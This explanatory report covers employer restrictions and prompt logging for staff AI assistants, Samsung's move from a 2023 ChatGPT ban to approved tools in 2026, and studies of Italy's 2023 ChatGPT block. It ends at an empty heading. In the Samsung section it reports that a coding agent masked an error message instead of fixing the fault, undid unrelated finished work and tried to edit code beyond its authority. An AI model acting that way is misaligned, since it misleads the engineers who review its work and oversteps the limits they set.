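# Restricting and Logging Employees' Use of AI Assistants to Guard Against Insiders

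## What it means to restrict or log staff AI use

Many employers limit or record how their staff use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These chatbots and coding tools are built on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Staff use them to draft letters, condense long documents and write software, and usually have to give the assistant the material they want help with. Whatever a user types or uploads is called a prompt, and in most cases it goes to computers run by the assistant's supplier. Samsung staff pasted company source code into ChatGPT in 2023, CIO Dive reported.

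Leaks of that kind are one reason for the restrictions. The other is that an employee might deliberately use an AI assistant to steal from the employer or sabotage its work. Measures against either reduce staff privacy and output, and labour law limits some of them.

### Careless and malicious insiders

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems or information, including contractors. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a slightly broader definition that covers any person who "has or had" authorised access or knowledge. This includes an engineer who left last year and remembers a design.

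CISA divides unintentional harm into negligence, where someone knows the rule and ignores it, and accident, such as mistyping an email address and sending a document to a competitor. With an AI assistant, the negligent person might be an analyst who knows that customer data may not go into a chatbot but pastes it in anyway because a deadline is close. An accident might involve a manager who uploads a spreadsheet and forgets that it has a hidden column of salaries. Both are careless insiders, whereas a malicious insider deliberately steals, leaks or sabotages. CISA lists personal gain and grievance as the usual motives for malicious insiders, and notes that some work with an outside accomplice.

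A malicious insider can use an AI assistant to take information out of the office, since text pasted into a personal account at work can be read in the chat history at home. An insider could also use a coding agent, which is an AI assistant that reads files, runs commands and changes code by itself over many steps, to search a large body of code for the valuable parts much faster than a person could.

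Most rules on staff AI use address the careless insider. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026 and, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), advises organisations to train employees on AI use, secure the tools they already have, classify sensitive data and review the agreements that govern AI systems. Those steps help people who want to follow the rules but do much less against someone who has decided to break them. The emphasis on carelessness is still reasonable given how common it appears to be. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Carl Windsor, security chief at the vendor Fortinet, attributes most insider data loss to routine negligence, including uploads to unapproved AI tools. SecureWorld also cites industry research in which 77% of organisations had lost data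 through insiders over 18 months, but that figure covers every route by which data can leave, so it doesn't show how much went through AI.

### Four measures, from a rule to a log

Employers choose among four main measures, each giving them a firmer hold on what staff do than the one before.

The lightest restriction is a written rule. It may set conditions, such as keeping customer data out of prompts, or ban AI assistants outright. A ban applies whether or not any technology enforces it. An employer that relies on the rule alone will usually learn of a breach only when a colleague reports it or information turns up somewhere it should not be.

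A block is a technical measure that stops company devices or networks from reaching an AI assistant. In a post about the business edition of its Chrome browser, Google (2024) described a softer version, a filter that can warn users about the policy on sensitive data and let them decide whether to continue to the site. A hard block is simple to run, but staff still have the same work to do and can use AI on their own phones. Some will turn to shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use for work without the employer's approval or knowledge.

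The third measure is to allow only approved tools. The employer supplies these AI assistants under its own contract and accounts, so that it can set rules and keep logs, and blocks all others. Staff may well find this looser than a plain block because they can use an assistant. But it gives the employer tighter control, since staff use the assistant through accounts whose settings the employer chooses.

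The strictest measure adds a prompt log and someone to review it. The log records who sent which prompt, when, and what the assistant answered or did. The reviewer rarely reads every conversation, because software can sort the entries and pass on a few. If nobody reviews the logs, the employer intrudes on employees' privacy as much as the fourth measure does but gets hardly more security than the third provides.

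### From keyboard to model

Suppose an engineer on a company laptop pastes a page of source code into an AI assistant in a web browser. The employer, or a firm working for it, can record that prompt at four points.

Security software on an employee's laptop can detect when they paste text into an AI assistant. Microsoft sells a control for pasting into websites that can record the paste and allow it (audit), stop it unless the user overrides the block (block with override), or stop it outright (block). The software has to classify the text before it acts, which may cause a short delay. It works only in supported browsers, so an employer that depends on it has to control which browsers staff install.

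Companies can also monitor AI use through the browser. Chrome's business edition can report when a user signs in to a particular site, including an AI site, and send that record to the company's security monitoring system. The record shows that the engineer used the assistant but contains nothing about the source code. Microsoft's Edge for Business has built-in checks on the content itself, which don't require the device to be enrolled separately.

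The prompt then crosses the company network encrypted. To read it there, the employer has to route all web traffic through a proxy, a machine that decrypts each connection, inspects it and encrypts it again. Microsoft offers network detection of text being sent to AI apps that the employer does not manage, but it works only on text in transit, not on text already stored in a personal account.

A proxy can also enforce the approved-tools rule. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how this works for Claude. The proxy adds the employer's list of permitted organisation IDs to every request. Anthropic's servers check the account in use against that list, and anyone signed in to a personal account gets an error message. The check also covers the keys that programs such as coding tools use to reach Claude directly.

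OpenAI has an equivalent for ChatGPT, and its *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes the extra work involved. People can use ChatGPT without an account, so the employer has to block the addresses that serve logged-out visitors. The phone and desktop apps accept only certain security certificates, so the employer can't inspect their traffic unless it has installed its own certificates on the device. It can instead block the apps' addresses, but that shuts out company accounts along with personal ones.

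The last place to log a prompt is with the supplier, which must receive it in readable form for the model to answer it. Customers on OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu plans can retrieve logs of their staff's conversations. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes these logs as append-only, meaning that entries can be added but not changed. Staff can lock a chat with a PIN, but the locked messages still appear in the logs. Only the workspace owner can grant permission to retrieve message content, which gives some protection against casual snooping.

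For the company's own accounts, this supplier log is the most complete of the four, and it does not depend on which laptop or network the engineer used. For a personal account, the employer gets nothing from the supplier and has to rely on the device, the browser and the network.

### Personal and company accounts

The account the engineer uses determines who can read the prompt afterwards and whether the supplier may train on it. It is easy to use the wrong one by mistake in ChatGPT, which lets people stay signed in to a personal and a work account at once and switch between them, although an Enterprise customer can turn the switching off.

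The employer controls the data on a company account. According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, an administrator may be able to read, export, retain and delete a worker's prompts and uploaded files and ChatGPT's answers, depending on the organisation's settings and the law. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* gives similar power over Claude data to one designated Primary Owner, who can request exports that may contain conversations and uploads. OpenAI commits not to train on business customers' data unless the organisation opts in, and its Enterprise customers decide how long it keeps their data.

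On a personal account, the user manages the record and the default is reversed. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows training on individuals' ChatGPT and Codex content (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent) unless the user opts out. Opting out in ChatGPT does not change Codex's separate setting for training on full coding environments. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer in it.

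Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents its new terms for personal accounts as a choice. Users on the Free, Pro and Max plans decide whether Anthropic may train on their chats and coding sessions, and Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and 30 days if they do not. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms permit training unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are accurate, but Wheeler's is more useful to an employer because hurried employees tend to leave settings alone. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* reserves the right to use conversations flagged for safety review even when users refuse, including to train the models that its safety team uses. The July 2026 summary in Anthropic's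 *Updates to our Privacy Policy* keeps the user's control over training and, like the 2025 change, does not cover company plans.

These terms are a large part of the reason to buy company accounts. They remove the fear that a secret will end up in a future model and appear in an answer to a stranger. The text is still disclosed to the supplier, which keeps a copy for as long as the contract and its settings specify.

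The line between the two kinds of account is not fixed. Under the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, the company may tell an employer that someone has opened an account with a work email address. If the employer later claims its email domain, the account may become a managed one, and the administrator may then gain access to data the employee may have thought was private.

### What a log can and cannot do

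A log of every prompt can deter insiders, but only if the employer tells staff that it exists. The effect is hard to measure because a theft that nobody attempts leaves no entry. Mika Aalto, head of the security-training company Hoxhunt, argues in SecureWorld that fear-based monitoring has failed to change behaviour. Aalto's firm sells an alternative, so the claim deserves some skepticism.

Companies can also use logs to raise alerts while there is still time to act. Software scans the logs for sensitive data leaving the organisation or for unusual behaviour, and products such as Microsoft Purview turn the records into warnings about particular people. Insiders are hard to spot this way because they are authorised users doing their jobs. An engineer who pastes source code to find a bug and one who pastes it to take to a rival may produce nearly identical entries. Aalto compares the search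 to looking for "needles in boxes of needles". Some alerts will therefore be false alarms, and each one puts an innocent employee's prompts in front of an investigator.

The third use is to reconstruct who sent what once the employer suspects something, which depends on how long the logs are kept. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days, so a customer that wants them for longer has to download them continuously. Security Today reports a research estimate, also cited by CISA, that organisations take an average of 81 days to contain an insider incident. That average covers insider incidents in general, not only those involving AI assistants. If an employer has not saved its logs and starts looking on day 40 of an incident, the first ten days will be gone.

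Company logs do not cover an employee who photographs a screen and uploads the picture from a personal phone over the mobile network. Anthropic's restriction on personal accounts does not help here, because it applies only on networks that the employer manages. Several developers also publish models that anyone can download and run on a home computer, in which case no outside supplier has a record either. The employer might detect files leaving the company laptop, but would need other security records to do so.

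The coverage of an employer's logs is the share of all staff AI use that they record. An employer rarely knows this figure, because it can count the prompts in its logs but can only guess at the rest. Careless insiders mostly use whatever tool is most convenient, so a good approved tool will bring much of their use into the logs. A malicious insider who knows about the logs has good reason to use a tool that isn't logged, so the logs are most complete for the people who pose the least danger.

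### Why AI developers have more at stake

Companies that build AI models face the same problem with higher stakes. Their main product is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them gets the model without paying for the research and computing that produced it. Research methods are even easier to take, since a way to train a model more cheaply may fit in a few lines of code or in someone's memory. Sabotage is another risk. Security Today reports that CISA's 2026 guide warns of insiders with privileged access who could poison training data or alter a model's parameters, although SecureWorld describes the guide's AI material as limited to the use of AI to deceive employees. Banning AI assistants would suit these firms poorly because their researchers now depend on them for the work that needs protecting, and the researchers' prompts can contain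 the secrets themselves. Unlike other employers, a developer whose staff use its own models is also the supplier, so it can record what reaches the model without asking another company for the logs.

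## Samsung: from leak to ban to approved tools, 2023 to 2026

Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of memory chips, phones and home appliances, has tried most of the measures available to employers. In a little over three years, it went from blocking ChatGPT to buying it for its staff. Its chip division (Device Solutions) and consumer division (Device eXperience) had different rules at almost every stage.

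### Three leaks in under 20 days

Samsung blocked ChatGPT at its workplaces until March 2023 for fear of leaks. On 11 March it opened the service to the chip division, on the grounds that all staff needed to understand a technology that depends on semiconductors. It replaced the block there with a notice telling staff to be careful with internal information and not to enter private information. ChatGPT remained blocked in the consumer division. Staff put company information into ChatGPT three times in less than 20 days, according to *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023), a report in the magazine Economist Korea that circulated in English as a machine translation.

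Samsung classed two of the cases as leaks of equipment information. In one, an employee got an error while running a program that downloads plant measurements from a database, copied all of the faulty source code into ChatGPT and asked for a solution. In the other, an employee pasted in code for identifying yield and defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. Chipmakers closely guard their yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, because a rival who knows it can estimate their costs. Tom's Hardware's English summary of the story describes the second upload as test patterns for finding defective chips, and adds that shorter test sequences save a manufacturer a good deal of money.

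In the third case, an employee recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it with Clova, an app from the Korean internet company Naver, and gave the transcript to ChatGPT to write up as minutes. The meeting's contents therefore went to two outside companies, although the response Jeong describes dealt only with ChatGPT.

All three employees were careless insiders trying to finish ordinary tasks. Samsung knew what each of them had entered, so either it had some record of the prompts or the employees told it. Jeong does not report which. Samsung investigated the three and reserved the right to discipline them. If it had learned of the leaks from its own staff, punishing them would probably make employees less likely to report future leaks.

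As an emergency measure, Samsung capped each question at 1,024 bytes. That was enough for roughly 25 lines of program code, where most characters take one byte. A Korean character takes three bytes in UTF-8, the most common text encoding, so the cap would allow about 340 characters, or a short paragraph. The limit would have stopped the three employees from pasting a whole program or full meeting transcript at once. But an employee could have split the text over many questions, and a short secret, such as a yield figure, would fit in one. Samsung also warned staff that it might block ChatGPT on the company network if there was another incident.

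### The ban of May 2023

In April Samsung surveyed staff about AI tools, and 65% of respondents considered them a security risk. *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) gives that figure but not the number of respondents, so the figure shows only that the company's worry was common among its staff.

Samsung's ban followed soon after the leak. Kim dates the memo announcing it to Friday 28 April, but according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2023), Samsung notified staff on Monday 1 May. The memo, sent to the consumer division, barred ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot on computers, tablets and phones in the workplace. Away from work, staff could still use such tools but could not enter company information or personal information related to their jobs.

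Samsung said in the memo that it imposed the ban because text sent to an AI service is stored on outside servers, where the company would have difficulty retrieving or deleting it, and because the service might disclose it to other users. Samsung also cited a leak of source code by its engineers. Bloomberg's report dates that leak to early April, which may be an imprecise date for the March cases or may refer to a fourth case. Staff who broke the security rules faced "disciplinary action up to and including termination of employment", according to Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. Samsung later sent Fortune a revised memo and clarified that the ban would last only until it had a secure way for staff to use generative AI.

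The ban applied to the consumer division, even though all three March incidents happened in the chip division. Company officials told Kim that the chip division was cutting back heavily on AI tools but had not banned them outright. Later Korean coverage often describes a complete ban across Samsung in 2023, which overstates the restrictions on chip engineers. Jeong had also described the consumer division as closed to ChatGPT in March, so the memo probably extended an existing restriction to other chatbots and staff phones, and added the threat of dismissal.

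### The years on Gauss

Samsung promised staff its own tools for translation, document summaries and software development. Its main substitute was Samsung Gauss, an AI model it built in-house. Using its own model addresses both worries in the memo, since text need not go to an outside supplier and Samsung decides when to delete it. Samsung can also keep its own prompt logs.

In June 2025, Samsung also announced a trial of Cline, an open-source coding agent, for developers in its consumer division, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces AI Coding Assistant 'Cline' for Developers*. Samsung first adapted Cline to its own security system.

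Employees did not widely adopt Gauss. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *Samsung launches groupwide AI transformation* (2026), some staff whose company computers could not reach outside AI tools moved work material to their personal phones, ran it through an outside service and moved the results back to company systems. The newspaper names no source for this and gives no count, so the number could be anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand. The account is plausible, though, because a block on company computers does not cover personal phones. Anyone who did this broke the 2023 rule against putting company information into outside tools and risked dismissal to use a better assistant.

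Samsung concluded that making good use of the leading outside services mattered as much to its competitiveness as developing its own model.

### The reversal of June 2026

Before opening outside AI tools to staff, Samsung had 2,500 employees try ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude in April and May 2026 and surveyed their preferences. Digital Today reports that the company then chose to give access only to employees who complete security training. Such training targets careless insiders, who may not realise that a block of code or a set of minutes counts as a secret. It also gives Samsung a record that the employee knew the rules, which would make later discipline easier to defend.

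On 9 June the Samsung group announced that all its affiliates would adopt outside AI services. Samsung Electronics, its largest company, opened ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini Enterprise to staff in its consumer division on Friday 12 June. Nam (2026) reported the plan the day before in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*. Samsung kept Gauss running because it is connected to the company's internal systems, so employees can use it for tasks that need those connections and choose whichever outside assistant suits their other tasks.

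Reports disagree about the chip division's use of outside AI services. Nam wrote that the division had no final schedule for them. A day later, Song (2026) reported in *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'… Samsung, SK, LG* that it was already using Claude, aimed to add ChatGPT that month and planned to add Gemini by the end of the year. Song's account fits better with TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design*, which draws on the Korean outlet Chosun Biz. The article reports that System LSI, Samsung's chip design unit, gave its software developers Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in May and later extended it to design and verification (checking that a chip design works as intended before manufacture). Some chip staff therefore had Claude Code before the consumer division officially had an outside chatbot.

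Claude Code cut one month-long verification job to about two days. That one job, chosen by people with reason to be pleased with it, is weak evidence of the average gain, but it helps explain why Samsung changed its mind. System LSI has about 6,000 employees, while Qualcomm, its main rival in phone processors, has roughly 52,000. The agent also made serious mistakes. It downgraded an error message instead of fixing the fault, undid finished work unrelated to the task, and tried to edit code it had no authority to touch. Samsung's engineers now review all the agent's output before it can affect existing designs. Blocking prompts would not prevent this kind of damage, which comes from what an agent can change inside the company.

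Samsung's contract with OpenAI came on 21 June. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) describes a rollout of ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex to all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and to consumer division employees worldwide. This covers chip staff in Korea but not in other countries. OpenAI calls the rollout one of its largest business deployments. OpenAI, which received the leaked code in 2023, thus became an approved supplier, under terms that by default keep Samsung's prompts out of model training.

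A day later, *SamsungElectronics Completes Rollout of 'OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Enterprise Versions'* (Han, 2026) described the three services starting in the consumer division, with the chip division and the rest of the group expected to follow. This suggests that the contract came before the full rollout.

Samsung's affiliates also began recruiting AI security staff. 서, reporting for the Korean news agency Newspim, counted 15 that advertised for experienced people from 9 June, including Samsung Display, Samsung Life Insurance and the drug manufacturer Samsung Biologics. Samsung Electronics was not on the list. The jobs covered writing AI policy, reviewing tools before use, preventing data leaks, watching for abnormal behaviour by AI systems and dealing with threats from AI agents. The group announced its plan on the day the advertisements went out and intended to introduce the tools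 that same month, so at least some affiliates probably opened the tools to employees before the new staff had started.

### What Samsung records

Samsung Electronics appears not to have published what it logs under the new rules, how long it keeps the logs or who may read them. It has also not said whether the 1,024-byte cap, or any similar limit, applies to the approved tools. OpenAI's announcement mentions only data protection, user and access management, and security controls. Samsung's page on its *Key Activities for Information Security* mentions a global monitoring system for suspicious activities, run by the company's Information Security Center, but does not link it to AI.

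경향신문's *삼성전자, DX 직원에 제미나이 제공* reported in July that Google provides Gemini Enterprise to Samsung's consumer division through a tenant, an area of Google's cloud set aside for one customer. The newspaper infers that sensitive data stays within a controlled boundary. This partly addresses the 2023 complaint about outside servers, because Samsung now has its own account to manage, but the data is still on Google's machines.

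Two affiliates give a better idea of what Samsung could be recording. Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, uses OpenAI's Compliance API, which gives any ChatGPT Enterprise customer access to staff conversations. ZDNet Korea's *[현장] 기업용 챗GPT 설계한 삼성SDS "보안·거버넌스 장벽 넘어"* reports that the company copies the data into its own database and displays it on a dashboard. The database holds conversation histories, app logs, alerts and counts of particular keywords. It also holds the records of people who have left or are on leave, whereas OpenAI's standard administration page lists only current licence holders.

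Keeping departed employees' records helps most in catching malicious insiders. An employee who plans to join a competitor may do most of the damage in the last weeks before leaving, and the employer may not suspect anything until months later. Samsung SDS can check its own copy of the records from those weeks long after OpenAI's 30-day retention period ends.

The same copy intrudes on staff privacy more than a short-lived log would, because it preserves whole conversations. Samsung SDS says the system can also measure the return on AI spending, so a database built to find leaks can end up informing judgements about how staff work, even if nobody intended that. Samsung SDS described the system at a sales event for corporate customers, where it was promoting ChatGPT Enterprise, and gave no figures for leaks found or false alarms raised.

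In September 2026, three months after the group opened the outside tools, its fund manager, Samsung Asset Management, was bringing in Splunk to detect leaks through shadow AI, the AI use that a supplier's log misses (김, 2026, *삼성자산운용, '섀도우 AI' 정보유출 막는다…新 보안체계 구축*). Splunk gathers logs from across a company's computer systems and analyses them together. The fund manager was evidently not convinced that supplying an approved assistant had stopped staff from using others.

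In November the Samsung Compliance Committee, which oversees legal compliance across the group, held a workshop for about 80 people on AI misuse, information leaks and access rights. 조 reports in *삼성준법위, AI 시대 준법경영 논의…법적·윤리적 위험 대응* that compliance officers from Samsung SDS and Samsung Electronics gave talks on adopting AI and on using it in compliance work. It is not public whether that work draws on employees' prompts.

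### SK Hynix and Hyundai

SK Hynix, Samsung's Korean rival in memory chips, also banned chatbots at work in 2023 and has restored access much more slowly. It built an in-house service on open-source models, which a company can run on its own computers. In June 2026, as Samsung was widening access, chief executive Kwak Noh-jung told a staff meeting that SK Hynix was reviewing Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise. According to The Korea Herald's *SK hynix reviews use of external AI tools, including ChatGPT*, Kwak said the company would begin in areas unrelated to national core technologies, industrial know-how that Korean law specially protects, and expand from there. Employees at the meeting asked for wider access to outside models and also raised the security risks.

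By 12 November SK Hynix had begun a trial of ChatGPT Enterprise at its headquarters in Icheon to find out whether staff can make their own work software by describing what they want, according to 황 (2026), *SK하이닉스, 사내 챗GPT 도입 시험⋯반도체 업무 AI 활용 확대 검토*. The company is considering keeping the data on servers in Korea. It has not decided whether it will ever use outside AI in chip research or production.

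Samsung restricts AI use mainly by person, giving access to those who have done the training, and has let an outside agent into chip design. SK Hynix restricts it by subject and keeps its most valuable work away from outside suppliers, which protects that work better if the main danger is disclosure to a supplier. But the engineers whose work is off limits have the same reason to use their phones instead that Samsung's staff had.

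How many do so is unknown. Chey Tae-won, chairman of the parent SK Group, said in June that over 90% of its members already used AI, as quoted in The Korea Herald's *Korea Inc. races to put AI agent on every desk* (2026). The figure covers the whole group and doesn't separate approved tools from personal ones.

Hyundai Motor has recently moved in the opposite direction from Samsung. Its staff could use outside AI services only through H Chat, the company's own platform. 세계일보's *현대차, 일부 연구개발 조직 외부 AI 사용 중단…보안성 재검토* reports that in late October 2026 Hyundai cut off that access for some research units that handle national core technologies, including teams in self-driving and robotics. Those units can still use models installed on Hyundai's own machines, such as Google's Gemma. The newspaper notes concern that research will slow down. Hyundai's decision suggests that large Korean firms have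 not all settled on Samsung's approach.

### Did the ban work?

Jeong, Kim and Gordon report no sign that the material from March 2023 reached a competitor. For that to happen through ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to train a model on those conversations, the model would have had to retain the passages closely enough to reproduce them, and someone at a rival would have had to ask the right question. Language models do sometimes repeat text from their training data, but they do it most readily with text that appears there many times, so they would be unlikely to repeat a plant's database program that was pasted once. The material could have leaked more directly through a security breach at OpenAI or through one of its employees, who Jeong says read prompts. In any of these cases Samsung might never have found out, as a rival has no reason to announce where an idea came from. The lack of a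 known loss is therefore weak evidence that nothing was lost, although the number of steps required gives some reason to think a loss through the model unlikely.

Samsung certainly lost control over the text, a real harm that the ban could reduce. Staff who had been pasting code into ChatGPT at their desks because it was quick would mostly have stopped once their computers blocked it and they could lose their jobs over it.

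Malicious insiders are a different problem. *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini* (Song, 2026) recounts how former employees of Samsung and SK Hynix have taken chip technology to Chinese semiconductor companies in recent years. Such people take what they know with them and may take documents as well. Blocking ChatGPT on company computers closes one way of sending text out but doesn't affect email, storage devices, photographs or memory. The threat of dismissal also does little to deter someone who is about to resign.

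The ban also moved some AI use to where Samsung could not see it. In March 2023, the company found three leaks in under 20 days and could identify what each contained. It could no longer do so once staff moved work to their phones. Their prompts also went to personal accounts, where AI providers often trained on them by default, which the ban was meant to prevent.

The ban probably reduced the total volume of company text leaving Samsung, because moving a file to a phone takes effort and most people will do it only when the task is worth the trouble. Nobody outside the company can say by how much, and Samsung may not know either. Its logs would have shown a sharp fall in the use of outside AI whether staff had stopped using it or switched devices.

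The strongest argument for the ban is that Samsung had no good approved tool to buy in spring 2023. OpenAI had only just announced a setting that let individual users keep their chats out of training, and its business offering with the same protection was not yet available. *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (Gordon, 2023) mentions a report that a private version from Microsoft might cost ten times as much as the ordinary one. A temporary ban was therefore sensible. By 2026 suppliers were offering contracts, company-controlled accounts and logs, and the assistants had become far more useful, so each further month of the ban sacrificed more output and gave Samsung less protection than at the start. The lost output is hard to measure in Samsung's case, but it was easier to estimate for Italy's national block on ChatGPT, imposed the same spring.

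Choi Byung-ho of Korea University's AI Research Institute gave a similar account of the company's reasoning, telling Song that security risks "naturally exist" and that firms adopt AI anyway because they judge the gains to be so large. The evidence from Samsung supports the point about gains better than the point about risks. A saving was reported on one verification job, but there are no public figures for leaks before, during or after the ban.

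### Restrictions at Apple, Amazon, the banks and Microsoft

Other large companies also restricted chatbots or warned staff about them in 2023. Apple restricted ChatGPT for some of its workers in May, according to an internal document that Gordon cites from The Wall Street Journal, and asked staff not to use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant owned by Microsoft. Amazon had warned employees in January not to upload confidential information to chatbots. JPMorgan and Bank of America reportedly banned ChatGPT, and Kim lists Citigroup among the banks that banned or restricted it. These measures were meant to prevent careless uploads like Samsung's, but the reports describe no leak at any of these companies. Much like Samsung, JPMorgan later gave staff an approved tool. In 2024 it began offering its own assistant, LLM Suite, which runs on outside suppliers' models. The 2023 reports don't show what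 Apple, Amazon, Bank of America or Citigroup allow in 2026, and their rules may have changed, as Samsung's did.

Microsoft's restriction was narrower. In May 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing that Microsoft employees may not use the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, because of the risk that data would end up in China and that propaganda would shape the answers. At the time, Microsoft offered customers DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud, where prompts do not go to DeepSeek. The ban therefore concerned where the text went and who ran the service. Similarly, Hyundai's researchers lost ChatGPT but kept Gemma. A rule like this inconveniences staff little, since they have other assistants to use. It is unclear from Smith's testimony whether the ban remains in 2026.

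## Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT: lost output and workarounds

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT across the country from Saturday 1 April 2023, a day after announcing the decision. The regulator said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a large scale to train its models. Italians regained access on 28 April, after OpenAI had responded to the authority's concerns.

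Italy's block helps show how much output is lost under a ban, although the Garante was not trying to protect employers' secrets. Nobody can say what Samsung's engineers would have produced in 2023 with ChatGPT, because there was no comparable group at the company without a ban. Italy's neighbours kept their access, so their programmers give a reasonable idea of what Italian programmers would otherwise have done. Many programmers also leave a dated public record of their work on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together.

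When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, the tool was four months old. It answered questions in a chat window, and users copied its code into their own programs by hand. The block is therefore better evidence of how people react to losing a tool overnight than of how much output today's staff would lose without coding agents.

### The report that output halved

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), two economists at Monash University in Australia, had results within three weeks. For *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, they followed 8,193 GitHub users, 1,786 of them in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They used difference-in-differences, which measures the change in Italy from the days before the block to the days after it, then subtracts the change in the other countries over the same days. This cancels out anything that affected all three countries equally, such as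 the approach of Easter. The remainder is the effect of the block, provided that nothing else changed in Italy alone that week.

Their preferred measure of output was the release, a packaged version of a program that other people can download and install. On an average day, about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile published a release. On the Monday and Tuesday after the block, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in Italy relative to the other two countries. Over the next three working days, the gap shrank to 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

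Kreitmeir and Raschky's abstract overstates this as a fall of around 50% in the output of Italian developers. They found no clear change in users' total activity on GitHub or in the amount of code users submitted, and no effect among users who listed no organisation. The fall in releases was the only significant result among eight comparisons for those two days, and with that many comparisons, one significant result can easily occur by chance. The estimate was also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a true fall of anywhere from about a tenth to nine-tenths.

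### How Italians got round the block

The economists attributed the dip to developers spending those two days finding a way back to ChatGPT. The usual way is a VPN (virtual private network), which sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country so that the user appears to be there. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate what Google's index of search interest in VPNs would have been in Italy without the block. On Monday 3 April, the actual index was 52 percentage points above their estimate. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week.

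A search shows interest rather than use, so the economists also looked at Tor, a network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through volunteers' computers. Ordinary use of Tor in Italy barely changed. Use of bridges, unlisted entry points to Tor that are harder for firewalls to recognise, rose by about 9% and stayed up all week. The economists had no daily figures for VPN use, which was probably the more popular route. Some Italians clearly looked for a workaround, and the Tor figures suggest that some of them found one, but how many is unknown.

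Many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their own devices and networks, so these methods were probably more common at home than at work. An employee whose company blocks ChatGPT can use a personal phone instead, as some of Samsung's staff reportedly did. In Italy the phone would also have needed a VPN, because the block covered the whole country, so an employer's block is easier to evade than Italy's was. Evasion reduces the lost output, but it also sends the company's text to a personal account, so the employer can't count on losing little output while gaining a lot of security.

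### Why the later paper reads differently

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which reaches a different conclusion. They tracked more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared the four working days from 27 to 30 March with those from 3 to 6 April. They recorded whether each user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day and how many of the user's proposed changes project owners accepted, instead of relying on releases.

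For Italian users as a whole, the block had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output, except for closing issues (marking reported bugs or requests as dealt with). The chance that a user closed an issue on a given day fell by roughly a third, from an average of about 1.4%.

The economists divided users by the age of their GitHub accounts. People with accounts from 2017 or later, whom they treat as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to have productive activity on the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users closed fewer issues, but their activity otherwise changed little. Among people working on the same project, the economists also found some evidence that experienced Italians produced less than their peers abroad.

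They suggest that beginners could not tell when the ChatGPT of 2023 gave them wrong answers. In a test they cite, 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also say that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

The two papers differ mostly because they measure different things. The 2023 paper's main result concerns a rare event in one group of users, while the 2024 paper's concerns everyday activity in a sample more than four times as large. But in both papers, the harm fell mainly on people with older accounts.

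The 2024 results need caution too. Account age is a crude measure of skill, since a veteran programmer may have joined GitHub late. The economists tested many outcomes and corrected for the risk of chance findings. The evidence that beginners' work improved in quality held up well after this correction, but the fall in issues closed by experienced users was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Public code on GitHub also leaves out most work that companies keep private.

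### A longer look at the same block

Four working days is a short time over which to measure software output, since a single feature can take weeks. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the Italian block over a longer period, covering the eight weeks before it, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks afterwards. They followed 88,022 users and compared Italy with France and Portugal. Their measure of productivity combined starting projects, saving changes to code and proposing changes to other people's projects.

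Losing ChatGPT cut that measure by 6.4%. Developers also used 8.4% fewer programming languages that were new to them, which the study treats as a sign of learning. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more. Novices gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, the reverse of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

The studies may conflict because their windows differ in length. A beginner who loses ChatGPT might write better code for a few days, with fewer bad answers to follow, and then get stuck on problems it would have helped to solve. Kreitmeir and Raschky saw the beginners' improvement shrink by the end of their four days. A longer window also includes events unrelated to ChatGPT. For example, 25 April is a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France, and one day is about 5% of the working days in a four-week block.

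The 6.4% estimate is more useful to an employer, because a company's ban lasts for months or years. It probably understates how much a complete ban would have reduced output, even in 2023, because Italian developers could still use GitHub Copilot, which the block did not cover, and some of them reached ChatGPT despite the block.

### Trials with later tools

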